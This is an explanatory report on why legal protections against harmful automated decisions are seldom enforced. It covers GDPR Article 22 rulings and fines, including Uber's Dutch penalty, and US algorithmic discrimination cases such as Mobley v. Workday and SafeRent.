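# Why AI rights written as principles are rarely litigated, and what that means for frontier AI safety law

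## What is a principles-based AI right, and what would enforcing it look like?

A principles-based AI right is a legal protection against harmful automated systems. It names a general quality, such as fairness or reasonable care, and leaves the details open. Lawmakers write protections this way because software changes faster than statutes and nobody can list in advance every way a hiring program or a credit score might wrong someone. But somebody must later decide what "fair" required in a particular case, and that only happens if a person, a regulator or an organisation brings the case.

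Three older bodies of law provide such protections. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to handle personal data fairly and, in Article 22, restricts solely automated decisions, those made without meaningful human involvement. Anti-discrimination law forbids employers, lenders and landlords from disadvantaging people because of traits such as race, sex or age. It often also forbids practices that affect a protected group unequally, known as disparate impact, even without proof of intent. Consumer-protection law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, including false claims about what an AI product can do. Newer frontier AI safety laws require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to publish how they assess and limit severe risks and to report critical safety incidents. Individuals seldom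 sue over automated systems under the older laws, which raises the question of whether anyone will enforce the newer ones.

### Principles and rules

A principle, which lawyers also call a standard, is a duty whose content is decided when someone applies it. A rule is a duty specific enough that people can know its content beforehand. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the requirement that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" as an example of a principle. New York City's Local Law 144 contains a rule that, since July 2023, has required employers in the city to commission and publish a bias audit if they use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, calls it the world's first of its kind for commercial products.

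An inspector can look for a published audit without judging whether the tool is fair. This makes the rule easy to check, but an unfair tool can also satisfy it. For example, the audits cover only race and gender, so a tool that screens out older applicants could pass.

The usual account of the trade-off between rules and principles is economic. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a judge or regulator decides what a principle requires afterwards. Rules therefore cost more to write, because lawmakers must do the research up front, but principles cost more to apply, because everyone who wants to obey one must work out what it requires, and whoever judges the case must then work it out again.

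To use invented figures, suppose a legislature spends $10 million researching and writing a rule and $1 million on a principle, and that each application then costs $500 in legal work under the rule and $5,000 under the principle. The rule costs $9 million more to write but saves $4,500 per application, so it pays for itself after 2,000 applications. A duty that arises whenever an employer screens job applicants would quickly pass that number, but one that binds a few frontier developers might never reach it. However, one mistake in that setting could cost far more than any legal bill.

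Kaplow adds that where people can easily find out what a rule requires of them, their conduct is more likely to match the law than it would be under a principle that gets its meaning only after they have acted. Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's meaning is set from how detailed the law is. A rule can be crude (no automated rejections at all) or run to hundreds of pages.

All of this assumes that somebody eventually applies the law. If nobody brings a case, a principle stays as open to interpretation as when it was enacted, whereas a company can read a rule and know what it requires even if no court has ruled on it. Principles therefore depend more on enforcement than rules do. Schuett and colleagues accept this for frontier AI. They recommend starting near the principles end of a spectrum between principles and rules, since safety practices are still immature, but only with close oversight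 by regulators and outside parties and an urgent effort to build up the regulators' expertise.

### Who holds the right, and who enforces it

Some legal duties protect particular people, and others protect the public at large. If a bank's software refuses someone a loan, that person can complain that the decision wronged them. When a developer files an incident report a week late, no individual has quite the same complaint, even if the delay puts many people at risk. People can sue over a breach without waiting for an authority to act only if the law gives them a private right of action, and lawmakers often withhold one.

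The word "right" in a statute does not settle what kind of duty the statute contains or whether individuals can enforce it. In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, Mei and Sag (2025) argue that the GDPR and the EU's AI Act use the language of fundamental rights but work mainly as tools for managing risk and balancing interests. Their claim is about the laws' purpose, and the GDPR does let individuals go to court. In *Against AI Half Measures*, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues draw on thirty years of privacy law to argue that individual rights cannot solve problems built into the structure of a market, though they also want people to be able to sue, as one of several stronger measures.

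Enforcement can take three forms. Individuals can complain or sue for themselves. Public authorities, such as a data protection authority or a state attorney general, can investigate and impose or seek penalties. A class representative, union or consumer organisation can bring a collective action, which is one case on behalf of many people.

Federal court opinions give a rough picture of who sues over AI in the US. Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, collected 559 federal opinions involving AI, issued between 2006 and April 2026. In 217 of them, AI was only a tool of the legal process, as when a litigant filed a document written by a chatbot. Individuals were plaintiffs in 150 of the other 342, including 37 class actions, while companies were plaintiffs in 138 and government bodies in 21.

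Those figures are weak evidence that individuals sue over AI freely. They cover two decades, and many of the individual claims had little to do with automated decisions, including more than a quarter that involved intellectual property. Only 22 of the 559 opinions concerned discrimination or fairness. The government figure probably understates public enforcement, because there is no federal opinion when an authority fines a company itself or settles before a judge rules.

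### From breach to remedy

Suppose a 52-year-old applies for a job through a website whose software ranks applicants and unlawfully marks down older people. Six things have to happen before the applicant gets any remedy.

The applicant must first notice a harm, a step that Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) call "naming" in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*. Their example is shipyard workers who took it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath, and who could claim compensation only once they saw the condition as a disease, asbestosis. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that the amount of disputing in a society depends more on naming than on any later decision. The job applicant is arguably worse placed than the shipyard workers, who at least had a symptom. A rejection email looks the same whether or not the ranking was fair, and the unfairness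 shows only when someone compares the results of many applicants.

Next the applicant must attribute the harm to a system and to whoever is responsible for it, a step Felstiner and colleagues call "blaming". The applicant has to learn that software was involved, and then whether the employer or the company that sold the tool is at fault.

The grievance then needs a legal ground. Age discrimination has one, but many other harms do not fit one so easily. Yu and Hutson compared their set of court opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms from AI. They found no clear counterpart in the case law for the database's 84 incidents of large-scale disinformation and surveillance, or for its 261 incidents of system failures and safety problems.

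Once applicants have grounds for a complaint, they can take it to the employer, a regulator or a court. Felstiner and colleagues call this "claiming", and they count a claim as a dispute once the other side refuses it, offers less or stalls. Many disputes end at this stage for reasons unrelated to the software. Yu and Hutson list contract clauses that force people into private arbitration, and challenges to whether the plaintiff's injury is concrete enough to sue over.

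The person suing must then prove the claim, but the company usually holds the evidence. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe how the person suing must show why access to the system is necessary before seeing inside it, but the facts that would show this are inside the system.

Their clearest numbers come from TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a DNA sample points to a given person. Parties asked for its source code in 24 proceedings, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. A request succeeded in the New Jersey case *State v. Pickett* partly because the defence could point to a flaw in a similar program. Experts had found that flaw only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered the release of that program's code. Disputes over hiring tools differ from disputes over forensic evidence,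 so the refusal rate may differ too, but the same circular argument applies because a party can need the code to find the flaw that would justify its disclosure.

The last step is the remedy, which might be money, a new decision or an order to change the software. But Cen and colleagues found that when courts forced companies to disclose material that exposed clear flaws, the parties often settled instead of going to judgment.

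Losses at each step multiply. If half the people who reached each of the six steps got past it, 1,000 wronged applicants would yield about 16 remedies. The real rates are unknown and surely differ between steps. Felstiner and colleagues report that most people drop out early, before they have complained to anyone. They conclude that cheaper courts and free lawyers mainly help the people who do complain, who tend to be better off.

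### Why a low case count is ambiguous

The enforcement gap is the difference between how often somebody breaches a duty and how often a breach has any legal consequence. Court records cover only some of those consequences and don't show how often breaches occur, so a low case count on its own could have at least four explanations. Companies may be complying. They may be breaking the law without anyone noticing. They may be settling complaints privately. Or the right may be unusable because people who try to rely on it lack the money, evidence or legal grounds to succeed.

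Even the disputes that reach court are recorded incompletely. Most lawsuits end without a published opinion, and researchers find only the opinions that match their search terms. Yu and Hutson searched the first ten pages of opinions for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", so they could have missed a judgment that mentions only an "algorithm", and they would have missed anything in a state court. A harder problem is that the total number of injuries is unknown, so we can't calculate what share leads to litigation. Surveys that ask people about their grievances help estimate that total, but *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* points out that victims never perceive many of their injuries, which therefore cannot be recorded.

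Incident databases are a partial substitute. In the AI Incident Database, 147 incidents, about 15% of the total, involved unfair discrimination or unequal performance across groups, compared with about 4% of the court opinions Yu and Hutson studied. The contrast is suggestive but fairly weak evidence, because the database includes incidents from around the world, many of which no US federal court could hear, and an incident may not have broken any law.

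Better evidence would have to come from outside the courts, and each reading predicts something different there.

| Reading of a low count | What else should be true | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Companies comply | Independent tests find few breaches | Random inspections; matched test applications that differ only in, say, age |
| Breaches go undetected | Tests find many breaches, and the people affected do not know of them | The same tests, plus surveys of those people |
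| Companies settle privately | Complaints and new lawsuits far outnumber judgments, and money changes hands | Court dockets, insurers' claims data, regulators' settlement records |
| The right is unusable | People complain, then lose or give up early | Grounds for dismissal, complaints that regulators close without a decision, lawyers' reasons for refusing cases |

The tests matter most, because without a breach rate nobody can rule out compliance. They are also the hardest to run, because they need either access to the system or a great many trial applications. A duty to publish makes part of the job easier. Under Local Law 144, for example, anyone can check whether an employer has posted an audit. But an employer with no posted audit may be breaking the law or may not use a tool the law covers, and outsiders can't tell which.

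## How often have the GDPR's rights on automated decisions been enforced?

Authorities and courts have seldom enforced Article 22, the GDPR's limit on solely automated decisions. No published count covers Article 22 cases alone, so any estimate has to rely on broader counts and known decisions. In one of these, in August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million over software that locked drivers out of their accounts. Uber has appealed.

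### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 applies when a decision about a person is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can avoid the article by showing that either condition is not met, so most disputes are about these conditions.

The GDPR does not define "decision". A bank's refusal of a loan is clearly one, but many lenders buy credit scores from another company, and for years it was unclear whether calculating a score also counted as a decision.

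Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company could try to avoid it by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the software recommends. In joint guidance in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the outcome. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Report*, a May 2022 survey of the case law, describes authorities and courts examining a company's structure, reporting lines and staff training before deciding whether a human had really taken part. In April 2023, in a case that Uber drivers brought with a union's support, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the staff involved in deactivating drivers for suspected fraud had played little more than a symbolic role.

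Cancelling someone's benefits has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of "similarly significant" effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruiting with no human involved. The Forum found that authorities also ask whether the system draws inferences about people's behaviour, and whether the decision changes what they do afterwards.

Even when all the elements are present, a company may automate the decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must include its own safeguards. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, face tighter limits.

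Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject" to these decisions. Data protection authorities read this as a prohibition, and the EU Court of Justice later agreed. A company therefore breaks the law with its first unlawful decision, whether or not anyone notices. The wording could also be read as a right that people must invoke, which would let a company automate freely until somebody objected.

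Under a linked right in Article 15(1)(h), anyone can ask a company whether it makes such automated decisions about them. The company must then provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to volunteer much the same information when they obtain the data. A rejected job applicant could learn this way that software ranked the applicants.

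Before the GDPR took effect in 2018, Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive already gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated things like their creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. People hardly ever used it. In one of the few prominent rulings from that period, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against the claimant in 2014, holding that a credit agency could protect how it weighted the data behind a score as a trade secret. The court also reasoned that scoring amounts to an automated decision only if the lender acts on the score without any further examination. The GDPR kept the old right with modest changes and added much larger fines, of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

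### What the counts include

The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gathered more than 70 items from 18 countries of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the UK and the EU's own data protection supervisor. Only 19 were court rulings. The other fifty or so included enforcement decisions, opinions and general guidance. Some of these predated the GDPR, and some concerned systems that didn't meet Article 22's threshold. So by spring 2022, the Forum had found well under 70 cases in which Article 22 was enforced.

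The privacy organisation noyb, co-founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calculates in *Data Protection Day* (2025) that 1.3% of all GDPR cases before data protection authorities in 2018–2023 ended in a fine. The calculation uses the authorities' own statistics. Slovakia's authority had the highest rate, 6.84%, and the Dutch authority had the lowest, 0.03%.

These percentages cover every sort of GDPR case, most of which have nothing to do with automated decisions. They also measure fines alone, so a case in which an authority ordered a company to change its practice, and the company did, counts as one without a fine. noyb campaigns for tougher enforcement and brings many complaints itself, and it presents the numbers accordingly. For example, it sets the 378 fines that Spain's authority issued in 2022, a year with 15,128 complaints, against 3.7 million Spanish speeding tickets. That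 comparison is unfair to the authority. A speed limit is about as pure a rule as the law contains and a camera can apply it, whereas many GDPR breaches take an investigation to establish. (noyb does have a point about the simpler ones, such as a company that never answers an access request.)

The law firm CMS runs the largest public database of GDPR fines. Its *Executive Summary* (2026) gives 2,685 fines with complete records up to 1 March 2026, or 3,062 including incomplete ones, worth about €6.11 billion. CMS thinks the true number of cases is much higher, since countries differ in what they publish. Spain accounts for 1,048 of the fines, more than Italy, Romania and Poland combined, and CMS can't tell from the data whether that reflects stricter enforcement or fuller publication.

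CMS sorts GDPR fines by type of breach, but none of the nine categories in its *Numbers and Figures* (2026) is specific to automated decisions. The most common category is an insufficient legal basis for using data, closely followed by breaches of the GDPR's general principles. Security failures, failures to respect individuals' rights and failures to inform people come next. A fine under Article 22 might plausibly fall into any of several categories.

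A few fines cite Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined two food delivery companies, Foodinho (€2.6 million) and Deliveroo (€2.5 million), partly because the software that managed their riders lacked the safeguards Article 22 requires. Any list of such cases includes only those that were published.

### Reaching AI by another route

Authorities can also act against an AI system without relying on Article 22, and counts of Article 22 cases leave out such actions. Budapest Bank used software that estimated, from keywords and tone in recorded customer-service calls, which callers were upset, and ranked them so that staff could choose whom to ring back. Because staff made that choice, an Article 22 case would have been hard to bring. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority instead fined the bank 250 million forints (roughly €700,000) for breaching the GDPR's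 general duties. It found that the bank had no valid legal basis for the analysis, had not properly told callers about it, and had given them no effective way to object.

The Forum reported the same pattern across its survey. Where Article 22 did not apply, authorities had still protected people from automated systems by demanding detailed explanations, interpreting the duty of fairness to cover discrimination, and setting strict conditions for consent. Budapest Bank's customers would have gained little if the authority had insisted on Article 22. The low count for Article 22 therefore understates how much the GDPR as a whole constrains automated systems, though nobody has measured by how much.

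### Credit scores at the Court of Justice

The EU Court of Justice first ruled on Article 22 in December 2023, five and a half years after the GDPR took effect. The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but treated the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority declined to act against SCHUFA, and the applicant challenged that refusal in a Wiesbaden court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

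The Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from the lender, who does not know how the score works, but not from the agency, which does. The Wiesbaden court had also reported that a poor score leads to refusal in almost every case, so the score effectively decided the application.

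The ruling moved responsibility to the company that holds the evidence, which makes it the most useful development for Article 22 so far. But someone must still show how much weight a given lender puts on a score, and lenders don't disclose that. The Court also left German judges to decide whether a national law authorised the scoring, though it seriously doubted that the law was valid.

In February 2025, the Court ruled on what a company must explain about an automated decision in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer to be a poor credit risk. The customer spent years trying to learn why. Austrian authorities and a court found that the customer was entitled to an explanation, but the city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling refused, saying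 the company had already provided enough information.

The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this right, because few people could understand either. It might be enough to tell customers how far a change in their data would have altered the result, for example that they would have passed with a higher income or two fewer changes of address.

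Companies can still claim trade secrecy, but they must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in knowing. A national law that excludes access to trade secrets as a general rule is incompatible with this requirement. The procedure makes it easier for claimants to prove their claims, but only if they are prepared to pursue them, in this case over a €10 phone contract.

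Both rulings had visible effects in 2025. Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 after its software rejected credit card applications from customers with good credit records and the company did not adequately explain why when they asked. Austria's data protection authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from automatically scoring a person whom an energy supplier had turned away. Both cases concerned people refused ordinary consumer contracts, and both needed an authority to apply the law.

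### Uber

The largest Article 22 case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of Uber drivers. The GDPR allows non-profit bodies to do this. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint covered the information Uber gave drivers, transfers of their data outside the EU, and automated decisions to cut them off from the platform, and the LDH supplemented it in 2021. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) puts the number of complainants at 171 in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group, helped the drivers try to obtain data on the algorithmic decisions affecting their work.

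The Dutch authority led the investigation because the GDPR's "one-stop shop" gives the lead to the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment, and Uber's is in Amsterdam. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Dutch authority opened its investigation in April 2021, after the CNIL had forwarded the complaint. It dealt with the grievances one at a time, fining Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data to the US without adequate protection. On 17 August 2026, some six years after the complaint, it fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated suspensions.

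That decision covers conduct between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software monitored how drivers behaved and how passengers rated them. It temporarily suspended drivers it suspected of fraud, for example for seeming to take needless detours to raise the fare or to accept trips they did not mean to complete. It also suspended drivers with low ratings, and the Dutch authority found that it shut them out permanently if the low ratings persisted. The authority concluded that no human took part in these decisions, which stopped drivers from earning money through Uber. It found that Uber had breached Article 22, and also Article 13 because it had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

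*Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) compares the fine with Uber's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion. The fine is around 1.85% of that turnover, a little under half of the 4% maximum. Only Meta's €1.2 billion fine of 2023 is larger. The Uber fine also equals more than an eighth of the total fines in the CMS database up to March 2026, even though the authority that imposed it has the lowest rate of fines in noyb's figures.

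Uber calls the fine disproportionate. Its objections, reported in most detail in Sterling's Reuters article *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, closely match the elements of Article 22. Uber says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, which bears on whether they had a significant effect. It also says it never automated permanent deactivations, which bears on whether the decisions were solely automated. The second claim directly contradicts the authority, and the appeal may depend on what Uber's internal records show about who reviewed which decisions.

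Uber adds that few drivers were affected, saying it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out the fraud suspensions, so it is unclear how many people lost income. The Dutch authority has not published a total. Uber also told the Associated Press that the policies were "historic" and long discontinued (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026). The authority accepts that the violations have stopped, but it is hard to tell whether the investigation stopped them, since Uber was also under pressure from drivers' lawsuits in those years.

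By October 2026 Uber had appealed, but no court had given a final ruling. Courts do not always uphold large GDPR fines. In March 2026 Luxembourg's Administrative Court set aside a €746 million fine on Amazon, one of the largest ever, and sent the matter back to the regulator. If the Uber fine stands, the money will go to the Dutch state, not the drivers, who would have to claim compensation separately. PersonalData.io is preparing a class action for that purpose.

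Measured in euros, enforcement of Article 22 jumped in 2026 because of one complaint. It succeeded after six years, with 171 people behind it, an organisation to file it, and technical help in getting the data. A single driver locked out of an account for a few days would have had little reason to file a complaint alone.

### The law in December 2026

The wording of Article 22 may change just as authorities have begun to use it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups that opposes much of the package, the proposal would permit automated decisions under certain conditions, whereas Article 22 now prohibits them with exceptions. EDRi says it would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a human could have made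 the same decision.

The change to the contract exception looks the more important of the two. At present, a lender that automates its refusals can expect to be asked why a human could not have made the decisions. Under the Commission's text, the lender could rely on the exception even if a human could have made them. This would affect a great deal of credit, insurance and platform work, which is based on contracts. The safeguards would remain, so people could still ask for a human afterwards if they knew they could.

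National governments have resisted part of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026) welcomed an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. A later draft from May, in the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), returns to the language of a "right not to be subject to" solely automated decisions, but its explanatory preamble still says a company may automate a decision even if a human could make it. If that provision survives, companies would gain the looser contract exception while the article kept its familiar form.

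The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament settles its own position, which Rudl expects it to do in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until a final text passes, Article 22 applies as it has since 2018.

The same package could also affect how cases begin. The Commission wanted companies to be able to refuse access requests, or charge for them, when people abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A driver who requests data to contest a suspension might well be accused of such abuse. The Council's May draft would instead require the company to show an abusive intention, which is harder to prove. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, covers a European Trade Union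 Institute study arguing that the Commission's proposal weakens the data rights of all workers in the EU. The article's example of what access requests can achieve is Uber's drivers.

The UK kept the GDPR in its national law after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with provisions that generally permit solely automated decisions if the company provides safeguards. The company must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data. A British claimant will therefore usually have to show that a safeguard was missing, not just that the decision was automated.

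Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a new right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those used in recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. People can claim it when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right is not limited to solely automated decisions, so it still applies when a token human reviewer is involved. However, it does not entitle people to a fresh decision, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

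Article 86 of the AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission then proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, in some cases to December 2027, as part of a package to simplify the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced its approval of simplification measures in June. Article 86 is outside the chapter that the Commission proposed to postpone, but it depends on the high-risk category defined in that chapter. Companies may therefore be able to argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 yet. It is also at most four months old, so there has been little time for a case.

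## What has become of discrimination claims against algorithms?

Anti-discrimination law applies whether a person or a program made the decision, so claimants avoid the dispute over human involvement that dominates Article 22 cases. But they have to show how a program treats groups of people, usually without access to its records. Three well-known American cases settled for between $365,000 and $2.5 million. A fourth, against the software company Workday, is still going after more than three years. No court has decided whether the software discriminated in any of the four cases.

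### How a claimant proves disparate impact

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means deliberately treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Disparate impact, which most claims about software allege, requires no intent. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits workplace discrimination based on traits such as race, sex and religion. A disparate-impact case under Title VII has up to three steps. The claimant must first identify a specific practice and show, usually with statistics, that it causes significantly worse results for a protected group. The employer must then prove that the practice relates to the job and is a business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful practice with a smaller effect on the group.

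Courts handle housing and credit claims in much the same way. Age claims are harder to win because an employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if a less harmful alternative existed.

For the first step, federal agencies have compared groups' pass rates since 1978. If a screening program passes 30% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, the lower rate divided by the higher is 0.6. That is below four-fifths (0.8), so the agencies would generally treat it as evidence of disparate impact.

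The ratio doesn't account for chance. If each group has 10 applicants, the program passed three from one and five from the other, a gap of less than one standard deviation, which luck could easily produce. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the same rates give a gap of about nine standard deviations, and courts usually look for two or three. The ratio can also miss a real effect. Pass rates of 48% and 50% give a reassuring 0.96, but with 100,000 applicants in each group that gap is also about nine standard deviations. The records of a vendor whose software handles millions of applications could therefore contain very strong evidence of a small effect, and courts disagree about whether a small effect is enough to support a claim.

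In principle, the third step is easier with software than with human judgement. A company can remove one variable from a model, rerun old applications and see whether the model predicts as well with a smaller gap between groups. But only someone with both the model and the applicants' data can run that test.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). He sued Workday in 2023, alleging disparate impact by race, age and disability. One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and grades the match from "strong" to "low".

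Workday did not employ anyone involved, so Mobley first had to show that the law covered a software vendor. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job-discrimination law, had backed Mobley.

In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Employers give the software's grades different weight, and applicants have different qualifications. But Lin reasoned in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that whether the software marks down older people has the same answer for every applicant, and if it does, they all competed on unequal terms. Workday objected that its software made no recommendations,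 but its website advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". At this stage, Lin asked little more than whether the allegations were plausible, and left the evidence for later.

In March 2026, Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination law, although two federal appeals courts elsewhere had held that only existing employees can (HR Dive, 2026). In June, Lin allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that Workday is directly liable under that law for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers are liable. Lin also held that the law can cover applicants outside California, since Workday allegedly runs the tools from its headquarters there. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately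 (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

The plaintiffs then asked the court to certify classes covering race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed that request and moved to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), drawing on the court filings, reports Workday's arguments that two different companies built the three features in dispute, that each employer chooses whether to switch them on, and that there is no evidence the software ever scored most of the people who joined. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data it had to hand over does not include it.

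The last point is potentially the most damaging. A disparate-impact claim starts by comparing groups, and nobody can compare older with younger applicants if the records omit age. The plaintiffs might be able to estimate age from graduation dates or work histories, though Workday would surely dispute the estimates. The defence is also awkward for Workday, which says it tests its products rigorously to confirm they don't harm protected groups, because testing for age bias requires some information about age.

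Workday also makes a weaker argument, that the plaintiffs describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Most job applications fail everywhere, so even if a tool halved an older applicant's chances from 4% to 2%, nearly all of their applications would fail at both kinds of employer. Comparing rejection rates by age would settle the matter, but the declarations don't contain enough information to do that.

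Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. According to court filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through Workday's software, so a certified class could be very large. The court is still some way from deciding whether the tools are biased.

### Cases that ended in settlement

The case against SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants for landlords, took about two and a half years. In 2021 a property company turned down Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher (a public subsidy that pays part of a tenant's rent), because of a SafeRent score. Louis sent references showing she had paid rent on time for 16 years. According to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*, the company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

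Louis sued in May 2022 with another tenant, Monica Douglas, and a local anti-poverty agency. They argued that the score relied heavily on credit history, on which Black and Hispanic people do worse on average, while ignoring vouchers that typically cover more than 73% of the rent. SafeRent replied that landlords made the decisions. Cohen Milstein's *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al* recounts that in July 2023 the court refused to dismiss the federal housing claims. The court accepted that the Fair Housing Act could apply to a screening company that is not a landlord, because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that landlords relied on the score alone.

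SafeRent settled for $2.275 million without admitting fault, and agreed that for five years it would not score applicants who use vouchers. The US District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) certified the classes only for the settlement, and bars anyone from using it as evidence of wrongdoing. So nobody had to establish how large the disparity was. But the settlement did change the product, which awarding damages to Louis alone might not have done.

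The EEOC's case against iTutorGroup, which hired Americans to teach English online to students in China, was much simpler. The agency alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. According to the EEOC's complaint, as HR Dive reported in 2023, one applicant was rejected immediately, reapplied about a day later with the same details but a later date of birth, and got an interview. The agency announced that iTutorGroup would pay $365,000 to the more than 200 rejected applicants, which is less than $1,825 each on average (EEOC, 2023). The company denied the allegations.

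Many news reports described this as an AI case, but Seyfarth, a law firm, pointed out that the complaint mentioned only a date-of-birth field and an automatic cut-off. It was a disparate-treatment case, and the rule itself was the evidence, so nobody needed statistics. A model that inferred age from a graduation date and slightly lowered the applicant's ranking would not have failed such a simple test.

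In July 2025, the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle a case brought by the state's Attorney General's Office, also without admitting a breach. Earnest's lending model had used the average default rate of borrowers who had attended the applicant's college, and the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The office also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, and that until 2023 it automatically refused applicants who lacked at least a green card.

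Some of the allegations explain why individuals had not sued. Lenders must give rejected applicants the specific reasons, but Earnest's staff chose reasons from a drop-down menu that at times left out the educational variables the model used. When the software generated no reason, an employee had to supply one without knowing why the model had refused the loan. Earnest stopped using the default rate in September 2017, almost eight years before the settlement. An applicant who first learned of this use from the attorney general would normally have been too late to sue under federal credit law, which sets a five-year limit.

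Earnest must now test its lending models every year, keep records of each decision and report to the attorney general. The $2.5 million went to the state, and the attorney general decides whether borrowers get any of it.

The most discussed new filing of 2026 relies on consumer-reporting law rather than discrimination law. In January, job applicants in California sued Eightfold AI, which ranks candidates for employers, alleging that it compiled reports on them without their knowledge or consent. Consumer-reporting statutes require disclosure and a chance to correct errors. The applicants don't have to prove that Eightfold's rankings favour one group over another, which may be part of the appeal.

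### Indirect discrimination in Europe

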